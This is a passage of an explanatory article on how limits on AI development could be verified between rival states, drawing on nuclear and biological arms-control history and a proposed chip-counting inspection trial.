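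Supporters of a stricter halt accept serious drawbacks to avoid this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped write, would restrict research as well as chips. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets, but argues that racing would be worse.

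### What nuclear arms control can teach

Enemies can check on each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did while they had thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other. From 1972, their treaties allowed each side to watch the other by satellite and forbade interfering with the satellites. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

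They also didn't need to catch every violation. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of the planned START treaty on long-range weapons, in which the test was whether cheating would matter militarily and whether the United States could respond in time. By that standard, Aschenbrenner's fear that a little cheating on AI could be decisive is a good reason to set the limit well short of superintelligence, so that a cheater would still be far from reaching it.

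The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it. Large clusters of AI chips, like missiles, are expensive and hard to hide, but small AI experiments, like biological research, are cheaper and easier to hide. This history therefore supports limits on computing power more than a ban on research.

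Rivals can also test verification methods before they rely on them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a real explosion, and ratification followed two years later. American and Chinese officials could run a similar trial by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in one ordinary commercial data centre. Neither country would have to slow its AI development, and both would learn how much the inspectors could see.
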